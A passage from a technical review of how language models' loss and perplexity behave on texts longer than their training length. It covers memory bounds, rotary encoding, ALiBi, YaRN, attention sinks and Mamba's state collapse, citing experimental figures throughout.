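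An exponent of 0.6 to 0.7 therefore seems a reasonable working value for prose, and it makes the ideal curve somewhat steeper than Hilberg's exponent does. Applying this value to extreme lengths is risky. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so it is unclear whether the observed power law is a lasting property of language or an effect of limited length. Four million tokens is about 160 times the longest context in the main fits by Lufkin and colleagues.

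### What a memory of fixed size can do

If a model keeps everything it retains from the text it has read in a state of b bits, that state can lower the total loss on all later text by at most b bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values. A predictor that has read none of the earlier text could run the model from every possible state and average the resulting probabilities. The model's actual state has a weight of at least 2^−b in this average, so the average gives any continuation at least 2^−b times the probability that the model gave it. The predictor's total loss is therefore at most b bits higher than the model's, however long the continuation is. Over a million further tokens, a state of 10,000 bits can reduce the loss by an average of at most 0.01 bits per token compared with the best predictor that has read none of the earlier text.

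Chen and colleagues prove a closely related bound for adjacent blocks and combine it with Hilberg's conjecture. If the shared information grows as L^β, a model needs memory that grows at least as fast to capture all of it at every length L. They call this the L²M condition, short for long-context language modeling. Full attention more than meets it because its cache grows in proportion to L. A recurrent state of fixed size fails it at some length, and so do weights that the model updates while reading, which they treat as another kind of recurrent state. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues say that neither transformers nor recurrent models are optimal, because the ideal memory would grow only as fast as L^β.

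One test of the condition used artificial sequences for which the gap between a model's probabilities and the true ones could be calculated. For transformers modelled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the gap stayed steady up to 4,096 positions. For small versions of Mamba, a recurrent design, it widened, and only much larger versions did as well as the transformers. On PG-19, a small transformer and a Mamba model of similar size predicted early tokens about equally well, but the transformer predicted later ones better.

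The length at which a fixed memory must fail can be extremely large, however. Lufkin and colleagues estimate that adjacent 64 KiB stretches of a book share at least about 1,280 bits. The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-4B hold 12.6 million numbers, or about 200 million bits at 16 bits each. If the shared information grew from 1,280 bits with β = 0.65, it would not reach 200 million bits until each stretch was several terabytes long. Even a whole 100,000-token novel, ideally compressed at 3.3 bits per token, would take up only about 330,000 bits.

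The bound therefore doesn't explain why a recurrent model loses information from early in a long text. Models use their states far less efficiently than an ideal code would, partly because the update rule determines what to keep before the model has processed the later text that makes some of that information useful.

In practice, a memory is full when new material can enter only by displacing old material, which can happen long before the memory reaches its theoretical capacity. The loss curve may not show this. Take the example with β = 0.5, set h at 2.2 nats, and suppose that a model makes ideal use of the last 4,000 tokens but retains nothing older. From position 4,000 onwards, its loss stays at 2.3 nats, a perplexity of 9.97. A model with perfect memory would reach 2.2125 nats at position 256,000, a perplexity of 9.14. The limited-memory model's curve is flat because it loses old text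 as fast as it takes in new text, and the new text is always about as useful as the text it replaced. The gap between the two models keeps growing only because the perfect-memory model keeps improving, so the limited-memory model's curve alone doesn't reveal it.

### A wrong answer with almost no loss

Meeting the L²M condition doesn't guarantee that a model can tell two long texts apart. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions a transformer must get some inputs wrong despite having very low perplexity on them.

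The theorem concerns a copying task in which the model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to repeat the string. Suppose the model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then for every sufficiently large N, there is another string of N bits that the model fails to copy, even though its average loss on that string is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the average loss on the failed strings approaches zero as N grows.

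The proof uses a 2025 continuity result by Pasten and colleagues. In a transformer of the kind the theorem covers, changing one token of a very long input hardly changes the predictions, provided the last token stays the same. So if one bit is flipped in a string that the model copies confidently, the model outputs the original string again and gets exactly one bit wrong. If it gives the correct value of that bit a probability of one in a million and copies the other 9,999 bits with certainty, the mistake adds 13.8 nats to the total loss. Averaged over 10,000 bits, this is 0.0014 nats per bit, for a perplexity of 1.0014.

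The theorem applies to a decoder-only transformer, the standard kind in which tokens attend only to earlier ones, with a position encoding that satisfies a technical condition called compactness, as rotary encoding does. The model must always output its most probable token. The proof also assumes that no probability drops below a fixed positive minimum, which limits how much one mistake can add to the loss. Veličković and colleagues calculate the loss while feeding the model its own output, whereas an evaluator measuring perplexity on a book feeds it the correct text.

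Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, behaved roughly as predicted when Veličković and colleagues asked it to copy either a string of zeros or the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the probability it gave to the final 1 collapsed, and the average losses on the two strings converged, though noisily.

Besides the problem of averaging, perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose one model answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Another answers 90% correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999. The first model's average loss is 0.50 nats and the second's is 0.69, so the less accurate model has the better (lower) perplexity.

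Veličković and colleagues tested whether such reversals occur in practice by training a transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and they saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. Across these copies, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 on new strings of the same lengths. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so copies with lower loss tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

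The arithmetic of averaging also applies to ordinary text, but the guarantee of a mistake is much weaker evidence there. The theorem shows that a bad string exists at each large length, but not how common such strings are, and no one has a real model that copies an infinite string without error. Prose also rarely has a single correct next token, and its average loss is far from zero. Parity is an extreme case because changing any input bit reverses the answer, while only a small share of the tokens in a book depend strongly on distant text. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to rank models by perplexity beyond their training length without a separate test of accuracy.

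### Rising, flat and falling curves

A model can use distant text to lower its loss without recalling anything in particular from it, so a falling curve is not necessarily a sign of memory. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model entirely on artificial sequences from randomly generated programs, so it had never seen human language. They then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages without changing its weights. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the score of pure guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. The model had evidently learned much about spelling, vocabulary and phrasing from the text itself. An ordinary language model already knows its language, but it can still pick up an author's habits or a book's special vocabulary in the same way.

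Dębowski's *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) describes artificial sources in which shared information grows as a power law, but most of it identifies which of many possible sources produced the text.

The table lists the explanations that remain possible for each shape of a position-wise curve. The last column shows the expected average context gain if the short condition uses a few thousand recent tokens.

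| Curve | Possible explanation | Expected context gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | The later text is harder to predict | Zero or positive |
| Rising | Unfamiliar positions or states disrupt the model | Negative |
| Flat | The model ignores everything beyond a recent stretch | Zero |
| Flat | The memory is full, and old text drops out as new text comes in | Zero, or positive if the memory reaches past the recent stretch |
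| Flat | The model uses distant text well, but there is little left to gain | Small and positive |
| Flat | Distant text helps, but unfamiliar positions or states do equal harm | About zero |
| Flat | The text gets harder, and help from distant text makes up for it | Positive |
| Flat | The text consists of short documents joined together, so the distant parts are irrelevant | About zero |
| Falling | The later text is easier to predict | Zero or positive |
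| Falling | The model has picked up the text's style, subject or vocabulary | Positive if this takes more than the recent stretch |
| Falling | The model recalls particular names, facts or passages from far back | Positive, with large gains on a few tokens |

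## Loss curves of attention-based models past their training length

Attention-based models have produced rising, flat and falling loss curves. The loss of a model with rotary encoding usually rises soon after the text exceeds its training length, and most of the flat curves came from attempts to prevent this rise.

### Why the loss shoots up

In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) trained a 354-million-parameter transformer on 1,024-token sequences of web text, then measured its perplexity on sequences up to 16 times as long. The last column gives results for the same model with YaRN, a method that slows some of the rotations and needed no further training here.

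| Sequence length | Rotary encoding | With YaRN |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 1,024 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 2,048 | 293 | 16.1 |
| 4,096 | 840 | 48.6 |
| 8,192 | 1,413 | 155 |
| 16,384 | 1,631 | 271 |

Mean loss rose from 2.75 nats at 1,024 tokens to 7.40 nats at 16,384, so the model had lost most of its ability to predict text. If each figure averages a single pass from the start of the sequence, the low loss on the first 1,024 tokens pulls down the averages for longer sequences, and predictions worsened even faster than the table shows. Perplexity on the second half of the 2,048-token sequences would then be about 5,500.

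The slow rotations reach unfamiliar angles at large distances, but that alone doesn't explain why the model also fails to use the text right in front of it. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, offered an explanation. For a given query and key, the attention score depends on the distance s between the two tokens:

a(s) = Re Σⱼ hⱼ × e^(i s θⱼ)

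Here θⱼ is the rotation speed of pair j, and hⱼ is a complex number that depends on the query and the key. With 128 numbers per head, the score is a sum of 64 waves. Such a sum can take almost any shape over a limited range, and small values inside that range don't guarantee small values outside it. Chen and colleagues fitted such a sum to random points at distances below 2,048. It stayed roughly between −1 and 1 over those distances but went past 8,000 beyond them.

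Attention weights depend on the exponential of the scores, so even a much smaller excess distorts them badly. A token that scores 20 points above the others gets about 485 million times the weight of each. One distant token whose angle produces such a score can therefore take nearly all of a head's attention away from the nearby text. This would explain why, in the experiment by Kannekanti and colleagues, Mistral with its window switched off could not find a number only 1,650 tokens from the end. The fitted curve came from random points, not from a real model's queries and keys, so it shows that huge scores are possible but not how often they occur. When Chen and colleagues penalised large coefficients in the fit, the scores beyond 2,048 could stay about as small as those below it.

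Models differ a lot in how quickly they fail. LLaMA 7B, trained on 2,048 tokens, has a perplexity above 1,000 at 4,096. A small rotary model in *Train Short, Test Long*, trained on 512 tokens, improved slightly up to about 700 and then worsened gradually, to 32 at 2,512 tokens and 79 at 15,512. In *Jet-Long*'s tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B seemed fine at twice its native length of 32,000 tokens and reached 79 only at four times its native length. LLaMA and Qwen3 have almost the same number of rotating pairs that never complete a turn in training (23 of 64 in LLaMA and, assuming the same head size, 24 of 64 in Qwen3), so that number can't explain the contrast between them.

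Besides unfamiliar angles, *Jet-Long* lists a second cause, attention diffusion, in which a head spreads its attention more thinly as the number of tokens grows. Suppose a relevant token scores 8 points above all the others. It gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 8.5% among 32,000.

The values may matter too. García-Castellanos and colleagues propose rotating the values as well as the queries and keys. This lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 840 to 311 without YaRN and from 48.6 to 18.4 with it, even though the formula for the attention scores stayed the same.

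### ALiBi and its flat curve

The first well-known remedy was ALiBi, which *Train Short, Test Long* introduced in 2021. It does away with rotation and simply subtracts a penalty from each attention score:

score = query · key − m × distance

The slope m is fixed before training and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Distances longer than those seen in training only increase the penalty, so distant tokens can't get very large scores.

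ALiBi's penalty also makes distant tokens very hard to attend to. In the head with the steepest slope, a token 20 positions back has its weight multiplied by e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000. In the head with the gentlest slope, the same reduction occurs 2,560 positions back. ALiBi thus acts like a sliding window with a soft edge, so one would expect a flat loss curve.

The perplexity of the ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens fell from 19.7 on 512-token chunks of Wikipedia articles to 18.3 on chunks of about 15,500 tokens. On the longer chunks, a rotary model reached 79, and a model with the original transformer's sinusoidal encoding, which adds a position-dependent pattern to the input, reached 406.

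Nearly all of that improvement had appeared by 3,072 tokens. *Train Short, Test Long* attributes it to the early token curse, because the gain disappeared when a sliding window gave every token a full context. The model trained on 1,024 tokens showed the same pattern. With a sliding window, its perplexity worsened from 17.46 at 1,024 tokens to 17.92 at 3,072.

The longer context did contain useful information. An ALiBi model trained on 3,072 tokens had a perplexity of 16.96 in the same test, against 18.30 for the one trained on 512, though longer training sequences may also have improved the model in other ways. Xiao and colleagues later found that the loss does not stay flat indefinitely, because MPT, a family of larger models with ALiBi, broke down on texts vastly longer than the training length.

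### Position interpolation and YaRN

In 2023, researchers found ways to keep rotary encoding and still get a curve that falls past the original training length. Chen and colleagues at Meta introduced position interpolation, which replaces position m with m × L/L′, where L is the old training length and L′ the new one. To go from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, it divides every position by 16. This brings all distances back within the range used in training, but leaves neighbouring tokens only a sixteenth of a step apart. The model was not trained on fractional distances, but the waves in rotary encoding are smooth, so the error in scores between two trained distances must be small. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on this error that is about 600 times smaller than the best available bound on scores at distances beyond the training range.

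Interpolation kept LLaMA 7B's perplexity below 20 at 8,192 tokens without further training. The table shows results on PG-19 books after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at the new length. For comparison, one column gives results after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 8,192-token sequences without interpolation.

| Window | 7B, original | 7B, fine-tuned only | 7B, interpolated | 13B, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
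| 2,048 | 7.20 | 7.21 | 7.23 | 6.54 |
| 4,096 | over 1,000 | 7.34 | 7.04 | 6.40 |
| 8,192 | over 1,000 | 7.69 | 6.91 | 6.28 |
| 16,384 | over 1,000 | – | 6.80 | 6.18 |
| 32,768 | over 1,000 | – | 6.77 | 6.09 |

This is better evidence of context use than ALiBi's falling scores. Chen and colleagues moved the window only 256 tokens at a time, so every token had a nearly full window, except at the opening of each book. They also scored the same books at every window size. The fall in perplexity therefore can't come from chunk starts or easier text, so the models must have got some help from text thousands of tokens back.

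Longer windows lowered the loss only slightly, as theory predicts. For the 13B model, successive doublings of the window lowered it by 0.022, 0.019, 0.016 and 0.015 nats. With a Hilberg exponent of 0.65, each gain should be about 78% of the previous one, so these gains shrank somewhat more slowly than predicted. For the 7B model, the last doubling lowered the loss by only 0.004 nats, which may mean that the model was nearing the limit of how much text it could use.

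Interpolation slows all the pairs equally, including the fast ones that tell neighbouring tokens apart. According to Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, models extended this way began to degrade once the text was more than about eight times the original length, even after fine-tuning. YaRN instead treats each pair according to r, the number of full turns it makes within the training length:

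- If r is above 32, the pair keeps its speed.
- If r is below 1, YaRN divides the speed by the extension factor s, as position interpolation does.
- In between, it uses a weighted average of the old speed and the slowed one.

In Llama 2, which has a training length of 4,096 tokens, this leaves 21 of the 64 pairs unchanged, slows 18 by the full factor, and slows the other 25 by less.

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by (0.1 × ln s + 1)², which is 1.63 for a sixteenfold extension. This concentrates attention and so counteracts diffusion. Peng and colleagues derived the formula from the multipliers that gave the lowest perplexity at each extension factor. Because they tuned the method partly for low perplexity, a low score is weaker evidence of success than it would be for a method designed without using perplexity.

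Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with YaRN for 400 steps on 64,000-token pieces of PG-19 books, then for another 200 steps with the larger extension factor needed for 128,000 tokens. They report that the model also worked at 128,000 tokens, although the training pieces stayed at 64,000. García-Castellanos and colleagues did no fine-tuning, which is probably one reason YaRN only delayed the rise in loss in their experiment.

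Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, argue that adjusting the speeds can't solve the problem at every length. In the single attention head they analyse, fast pairs make scores fluctuate with distance, sometimes enough to reverse a preference. For example, a head that should score countries highly might score "France" above "chair" at one distance but below it at another. Slow pairs are steadier but hardly distinguish one position from the next. As the context grows, more pairs turn often enough to behave like fast ones. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison between two tokens must either reverse too often or fail to separate adjacent positions. The theorem doesn't give a maximum length for a whole model, whose many heads can each do part of the work.

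### Attention sinks and the four-million-token run

All these methods still let the cache grow with the text. A sliding window would stop that growth, but Xiao and colleagues found that adding one to a model trained with full attention ruins its predictions. On the first book of the PG-19 test set, about 65,000 tokens long, Llama-2-13B with a cache of the last 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 5,158. Perplexity began to rise as soon as the first tokens of the book left the cache.

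When Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. It was still only 5.60 when they replaced the first four with line breaks, so the benefit can't have come from those tokens' content.

The explanation lies in how a head turns its scores x into weights:

weightᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

Attention weights always sum to one, even when none of the earlier tokens are relevant. The first tokens are a convenient place for the unneeded attention because every later token can attend to them. Xiao and colleagues call them attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token often gives the first token more than half of its attention in all but the bottom two layers. If a sink holds 60% of the attention and the software deletes it, the weights of the remaining tokens rise by a factor of 2.5. Repeated across layers, this produces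 internal values very unlike those in training. Mistral's window didn't cause such a collapse, presumably because its developers had trained the model with the window in place.

How badly a model suffers, and how many tokens it needs to recover, depends on the model. These are perplexities on 400,000 tokens of PG-19, with the total cache size held constant:

| Initial tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B |
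|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,360 | 17.90 | 460 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 12.12 | 14.99 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 12.12 | 15.00 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 12.12 | 14.99 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 12.12 | 14.98 |

Xiao and colleagues suspected that some models spread the attention sink over several tokens because their training sequences didn't all begin with the same token. They tested this by training small models with a special learned token at the start of every sequence. For these models, keeping that one token in the cache along with the most recent tokens was enough to keep perplexity stable.

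StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones, and numbers them by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 of the text, they get positions 0 to 6, and the next token gets position 7. The model therefore never handles a distance greater than the cache size, however long the text becomes.

A slower method, which needs no sinks, restarts the model on the last few thousand tokens every time it predicts a new one. On texts of 20,000 tokens, StreamingLLM had almost the same perplexity as this method and ran up to 22 times faster. Its loss was therefore about the same as that of a model that has read only the recent text.

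For the four-million-token run, Xiao and colleagues joined the 100 books of the PG-19 test set and tested ten models from four families, including Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The Llama-2 models had a cache of 2,048 tokens, and the others had 1,024. Perplexity stayed stable apart from fluctuations at the boundaries between books.

At both token 3,000 and token 3,999,999, a Llama-2 model in this run could attend to four tokens from the start of the first book and about 2,044 recent ones. The model's task does not change in between, so a flat curve over the first ten thousand tokens almost guarantees a flat curve over four million. The longer run does add evidence that errors did not build up, as they could have in principle because each cached value depends on slightly older ones.

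Bigger caches did not always lower perplexity. Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 9.73 with a cache of 512 tokens, 9.08 with 2,048 and 9.59 with 4,096. MPT-7B's rose steadily, from 14.12 with 256 tokens to 14.99 with 2,048. Xiao and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were not fully using even the text in the cache.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" states that StreamingLLM "does not extend the models' context window or enhance their long-term memory capabilities", and that it is unsuitable for summarising long documents or answering questions about them. Two of the paper's experiments show the difference between processing a long text and remembering it. In the first, Llama-2-70B-Chat received a continuous stream of school science questions. With StreamingLLM, it answered 91.4% of the easier set correctly, about the same as when it got the questions one at a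 time. With plain window attention, it answered 0.1% correctly. The second experiment asked a different Llama-2 model for facts from a set distance back. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, its accuracy was 75% at a distance of 1,840 tokens and zero at 2,300. With a cache of 16,384, it was 29% at 13,800 and zero at 18,400.

### Sinks after StreamingLLM

Later designs gave heads a way to attend to nothing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in these models has a learned number b in the denominator:

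weightᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^b + e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

The weights can now sum to less than one, with b absorbing the rest. Since b is a model parameter rather than a token, it can't drop out of the cache. This is particularly useful in gpt-oss, where half of the layers have a window of only 128 tokens and so lose access to the first token almost at once. Letting the model learn b may be important, because a small model that Xiao and colleagues trained with b fixed at zero still rose to a perplexity of 29,214 when they kept no initial tokens.

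Another approach puts a gate on the output of each attention head that can shut the head off. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues in which gating reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model. Those measurements stopped at 128,000 tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines gates with recurrent layers and accepts a million tokens. For that length, Moonshot published benchmark scores but no measurements of attention sinks.

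Despite its title, the September study doesn't fill this gap. Its results come from four models of about one million parameters each, and its million-token tests of Kimi K3 have been planned, with thresholds fixed in advance, but not yet run. In the small models, gating did not reproduce the published reduction in the attention sink. Changing the training objective, but not the architecture, removed almost all of the sink. Sink strength also varied independently of how well a model recalled facts from different parts of the text, so removing sinks may not improve recall. These results are suggestive at best because the models are so small.

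### Falling curves from large models

The best-known falling curves appeared in Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 in 2024. They show the cumulative mean loss of Gemini 1.5 Pro on long documents of up to one million tokens and on code of up to ten million. Both curves fall all the way. Google's researchers fitted them with a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = αx^β + γ

Here x is the position, β is negative, and γ is the loss that would remain however long the text became. Hilberg's conjecture predicts a curve of this form. The curve fit well up to about one million tokens on documents and two million on code, but the code losses deviated from it closer to ten million tokens. The researchers suggested that repeated blocks of code might be the cause, because a block can be much easier to predict when it has appeared before.

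However, a cumulative curve can fall a long way after a model has stopped improving. In the example with β = 0.5 in Hilberg's formula, the ideal loss at position 1,000 is 0.2 nats above its floor. If a model predicts ideally up to position 32,000 and gains nothing from longer context after that, its cumulative mean loss still drops from 0.071 nats above the floor at position 32,000 to 0.036 at one million. An ideal model that kept using all the context would reach 0.013. More than half of the ideal model's drop would therefore appear even if text more than 32,000 tokens back were useless to the model. Gemini's close fit to a power law is better evidence than the fall itself, since the curve of a model that had stopped improving would level off at a higher value. But documents and code files can also become easier to predict as they go on, and the curves alone can't rule out that explanation.

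*Jet-Long* (2026) gives more recent figures for openly available models, testing several ways of extending Qwen3's context window without further training. Its own method leaves rotary encoding unchanged for the nearest 2,048 tokens. For tokens further back, it divides positions by the smallest whole number that brings them into the range used in training and rounds down, so at 128,000 tokens four neighbouring tokens share a position. The table gives perplexities of Qwen3-8B on PG-19.

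| Context length | Unextended | YaRN | Jet-Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8.64 | 8.93 | 8.64 |
| 16,000 | 8.61 | 9.16 | 8.61 |
| 32,000 | 9.25 | 11.51 | 9.25 |
| 64,000 | 9.18 | 10.75 | 8.63 |
| 96,000 | 19.21 | 10.69 | 8.71 |
| 128,000 | 79.37 | 10.16 | 8.51 |

The values in all three columns rise at 32,000 tokens, and so do almost all the results for two smaller Qwen3 models. That length is still within the native range, so the most likely explanation is that the text scored there was harder. Comparing methods at one length is therefore more reliable than comparing results across lengths.

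At 64,000 tokens, the unextended model had a perplexity of 9.18, while the same weights with Jet-Long's positions had 8.63, a difference of 0.06 nats. The unextended model was therefore already impaired at that length, although its curve looks flat from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and could be mistaken for successful length generalisation. Easier text probably hid the impairment.

YaRN's perplexity falls from 11.51 at 32,000 tokens to 10.16 at 128,000, but it is higher than Jet-Long's at every length. The test used a single YaRN setting, chosen for 128,000 tokens, which raised perplexity on shorter texts that the model could have handled without any extension. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the same setting nearly doubled perplexity at 16,000 tokens, from 11.59 to 22.28. Part of YaRN's fall therefore comes from the setting doing less harm on longer texts.

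## Loss curves of recurrent models past their training length

The loss of recurrent models often rises once a text exceeds the training length, sometimes until the predictions are useless. This happens even though purely recurrent models have no growing cache and no encoded distances that could go out of range, the two obstacles for attention-based models on long texts. Most of the evidence comes from Mamba, a family of recurrent language models whose three versions appeared in 2023, 2024 and 2026.

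### How old text stays in the state

In the update rule hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, Aₜ sets how much of the old state survives, and Bₜ sets where in the state the new input goes and how strongly. The layer then reads an output from the state:

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Cₜ picks out the part of the state that matters for the current prediction. The state normally starts at zero.

Each Mamba-2 layer has several heads, which are separate memories working side by side. In each head, Aₜ is a single number αₜ between 0 and 1, so the state is a weighted sum of everything the head has read:

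hₜ = Σᵢ (αᵢ₊₁ × … × αₜ) × Bᵢxᵢ

Old tokens fade exponentially, so the state should settle as new material replaces what has faded, but how soon depends on α. Suppose every token adds one unit in the same direction. With α = 0.999, the sum approaches 1,000 and reaches 871 after 2,048 tokens. With α = 0.99999, it approaches 100,000. It is about 2,030 after 2,048 tokens and 73,000 after 131,072, which is 36 times the largest value that training on 2,048-token sequences could have produced.

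### Mamba-2 and the failure to forget

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plotted Mamba-2's loss by position and found that it rose steeply on texts much longer than the training length, and more steeply for the larger models. On the passkey test, all the Mamba-2 models except the smallest, with 130 million parameters, had near-perfect accuracy within 8,000 tokens and poor or zero accuracy beyond 16,000.

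The models failed even when the passkey was close to the end of the text. A model that had only forgotten the earlier text would still have found those passkeys, so the earlier text must have been interfering with the models' memory of recent text, a failure known as state collapse.

The weighted sum suggests how this could happen. To recover what token s wrote, the layer reads the state in the direction Bₛ, which returns that token's contribution plus a remainder from every other token whose direction overlaps with Bₛ. The remainder vanishes only if all the directions are at right angles. A Mamba-2 head writes in 128 dimensions, so at most 128 directions can be at right angles to each other. Once those are used, old entries have to fade or they will interfere with new ones.

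In some heads, the first token hardly faded. In three of the first eight heads in the 38th layer of the 370-million-parameter model, it kept more than 99.7% of its original strength after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, it would take about 1.9 million tokens to lose half its strength.

Chen and colleagues then made the model forget more, without retraining it. In one version, they multiplied every α by 0.9999 and weakened new writes to the state by a quarter. In another, they kept a second copy of the state from r tokens earlier, let it decay, and subtracted it from the current state, which leaves exactly the contribution of the last r tokens. Both changes reduced the rise in loss, although the weaker writes made predictions on short texts worse. The subtraction is the cleaner test because it removes only old text. Since removing that text lowered the loss, the original model's context gain at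 these lengths must have been negative.

Chen and colleagues argue that the model had not learned to forget because its state was too large for the training length. If everything in a training sequence fits in the state without much interference, forgetting does not reduce the training loss. When they trained a 370-million-parameter model from scratch on 512-token sequences, its passkey accuracy improved during training on texts of up to 512 tokens but declined on longer ones.

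They also looked for the shortest training length at which models of different state sizes learned to forget. The results fell on a straight line:

shortest sufficient training length = 5.172 × state size − 4.469

with length in thousands of tokens and state size in millions of numbers. For the 370-million-parameter model, which has a state of 12.9 million numbers, this comes to about 62,000 tokens. The fit is very close, but it rests on at most five model sizes. The test for having learned to forget was also lenient. A model passed if its loss over a million tokens never exceeded twice the highest loss within the training length. The highest loss normally falls on the opening tokens, which have almost no context, so a model could get considerably worse on long text and still pass.

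### A stricter criterion, and what training does to it

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu use a much stricter criterion: perplexity may never again exceed its lowest value within the training length. Any lasting rise counts as failure, even one of 1%. Taken literally, the rule would also fail a perfect model with a flat curve, because measurements are noisy. The lowest of a thousand noisy points typically lies about three standard errors below the true value, and nearly all later points would lie above it. The criterion therefore only makes sense for smoothed curves. *LongSSM* (2024) defines strong length extension as perplexity that falls at every position beyond some point, and weak length extension as perplexity that never rises beyond some point. No finite run can confirm either property, because both definitions cover infinitely many positions.

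Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained Mamba-2 and gated linear attention, another recurrent design, on sequences of various lengths. When the training sequences were too short, perplexity rose sharply past the training length, and larger models needed longer training sequences to avoid this. That fits the idea of an oversized state, but it fits other explanations equally well.

The amount of training also mattered. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,024-token sequences failed on longer texts only after it had trained on more than about 13 billion tokens, which is 7.5 times the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling rule (roughly 20 tokens per parameter). A longer learning-rate warmup also made a 45-million-parameter model worse on long text. The recurrence and the state size stayed the same throughout training, so neither can be the whole cause.

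### Effective Remembrance

To see how strongly the opening of a text affects a model's later predictions, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu calculated Effective Remembrance from its predictions with and without the first t tokens:

EffRem(t) = ½ × Σᵥ | q(v | tokens 0 to T) − q(v | tokens t to T) |

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and q is the probability the model gives it. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the full text and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 without its opening, Effective Remembrance is 0.3. It is 0 if the opening makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of predictions don't overlap.

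The test for Mamba used a text of 8,192 tokens, four times the training length. Dropping a few tokens from the start should change the next prediction very little, but it changed the prediction of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 a great deal. The distant tokens were distorting the model's predictions, which on this measure alone could be mistaken for excellent long-range memory.

The values in the state of the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 were also spread almost twice as widely at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, because of a few unstable heads.

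### The unexplored-states hypothesis

A recurrent model's prediction depends on the new token and the state. In ordinary text, the distribution of tokens is about the same at position 50,000 as at position 500, but the distribution of states may differ. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore propose that models fail on long text because training covered only the states that arise early in a sequence when the initial state is zero. With enough training, a model fits those states so closely that it handles others badly.

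If they are right, starting the model from a more realistic state should be enough, without giving it longer sequences. They continued training three Mamba-2 models (370 million, 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters) for 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with four kinds of starting state.

| Starting state | Effect on loss past the training length |
|---|---|
| Random noise with one fixed variance | Slight improvement at 370 million parameters, failure at the larger sizes |
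| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states, set for each layer and head | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million, failure at 1.3 billion |
| Final state of an unrelated sequence (state passing) | All three models generalise to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state of the previous chunk of the same text (truncated backpropagation through time) | Nearly the same as state passing |

The closer the starting states were to those of real long texts, the better the models did. State passing worked as well as reading a text in successive chunks, even though its consecutive sequences were unrelated. To get a flat curve, the models therefore only had to adapt to a state that was already full, without learning long-range dependencies. State passing still starts one training sequence in ten from a zero state, so the model also learns to handle the beginning of a text.

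Training with state passing for 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, extended the length Mamba-2 could handle from 2,048 tokens to 128,000. Mamba-1 received 1,000 steps. After this training, the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 had larger state values than the original at almost every position, so large values alone can't have been the problem. Unlike in the original model, the distribution of these values stayed about the same as the text went on.

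Since a flat curve could also come from ignoring old text, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried the repaired models on three tasks:

- BABILong hides simple facts in long stretches of unrelated text and asks questions that require combining them. State passing improved the 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning, and the model kept what they call reasonable performance up to 256,000 tokens.
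- On passkey retrieval, they fine-tuned models on 2,048-token examples. Starting from fitted noise at least doubled the length at which the models could solve the task, and the 780-million-parameter model was perfect at 256,000 tokens.
- In a copying task, a small model trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens had to copy strings of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 27% to 47%.

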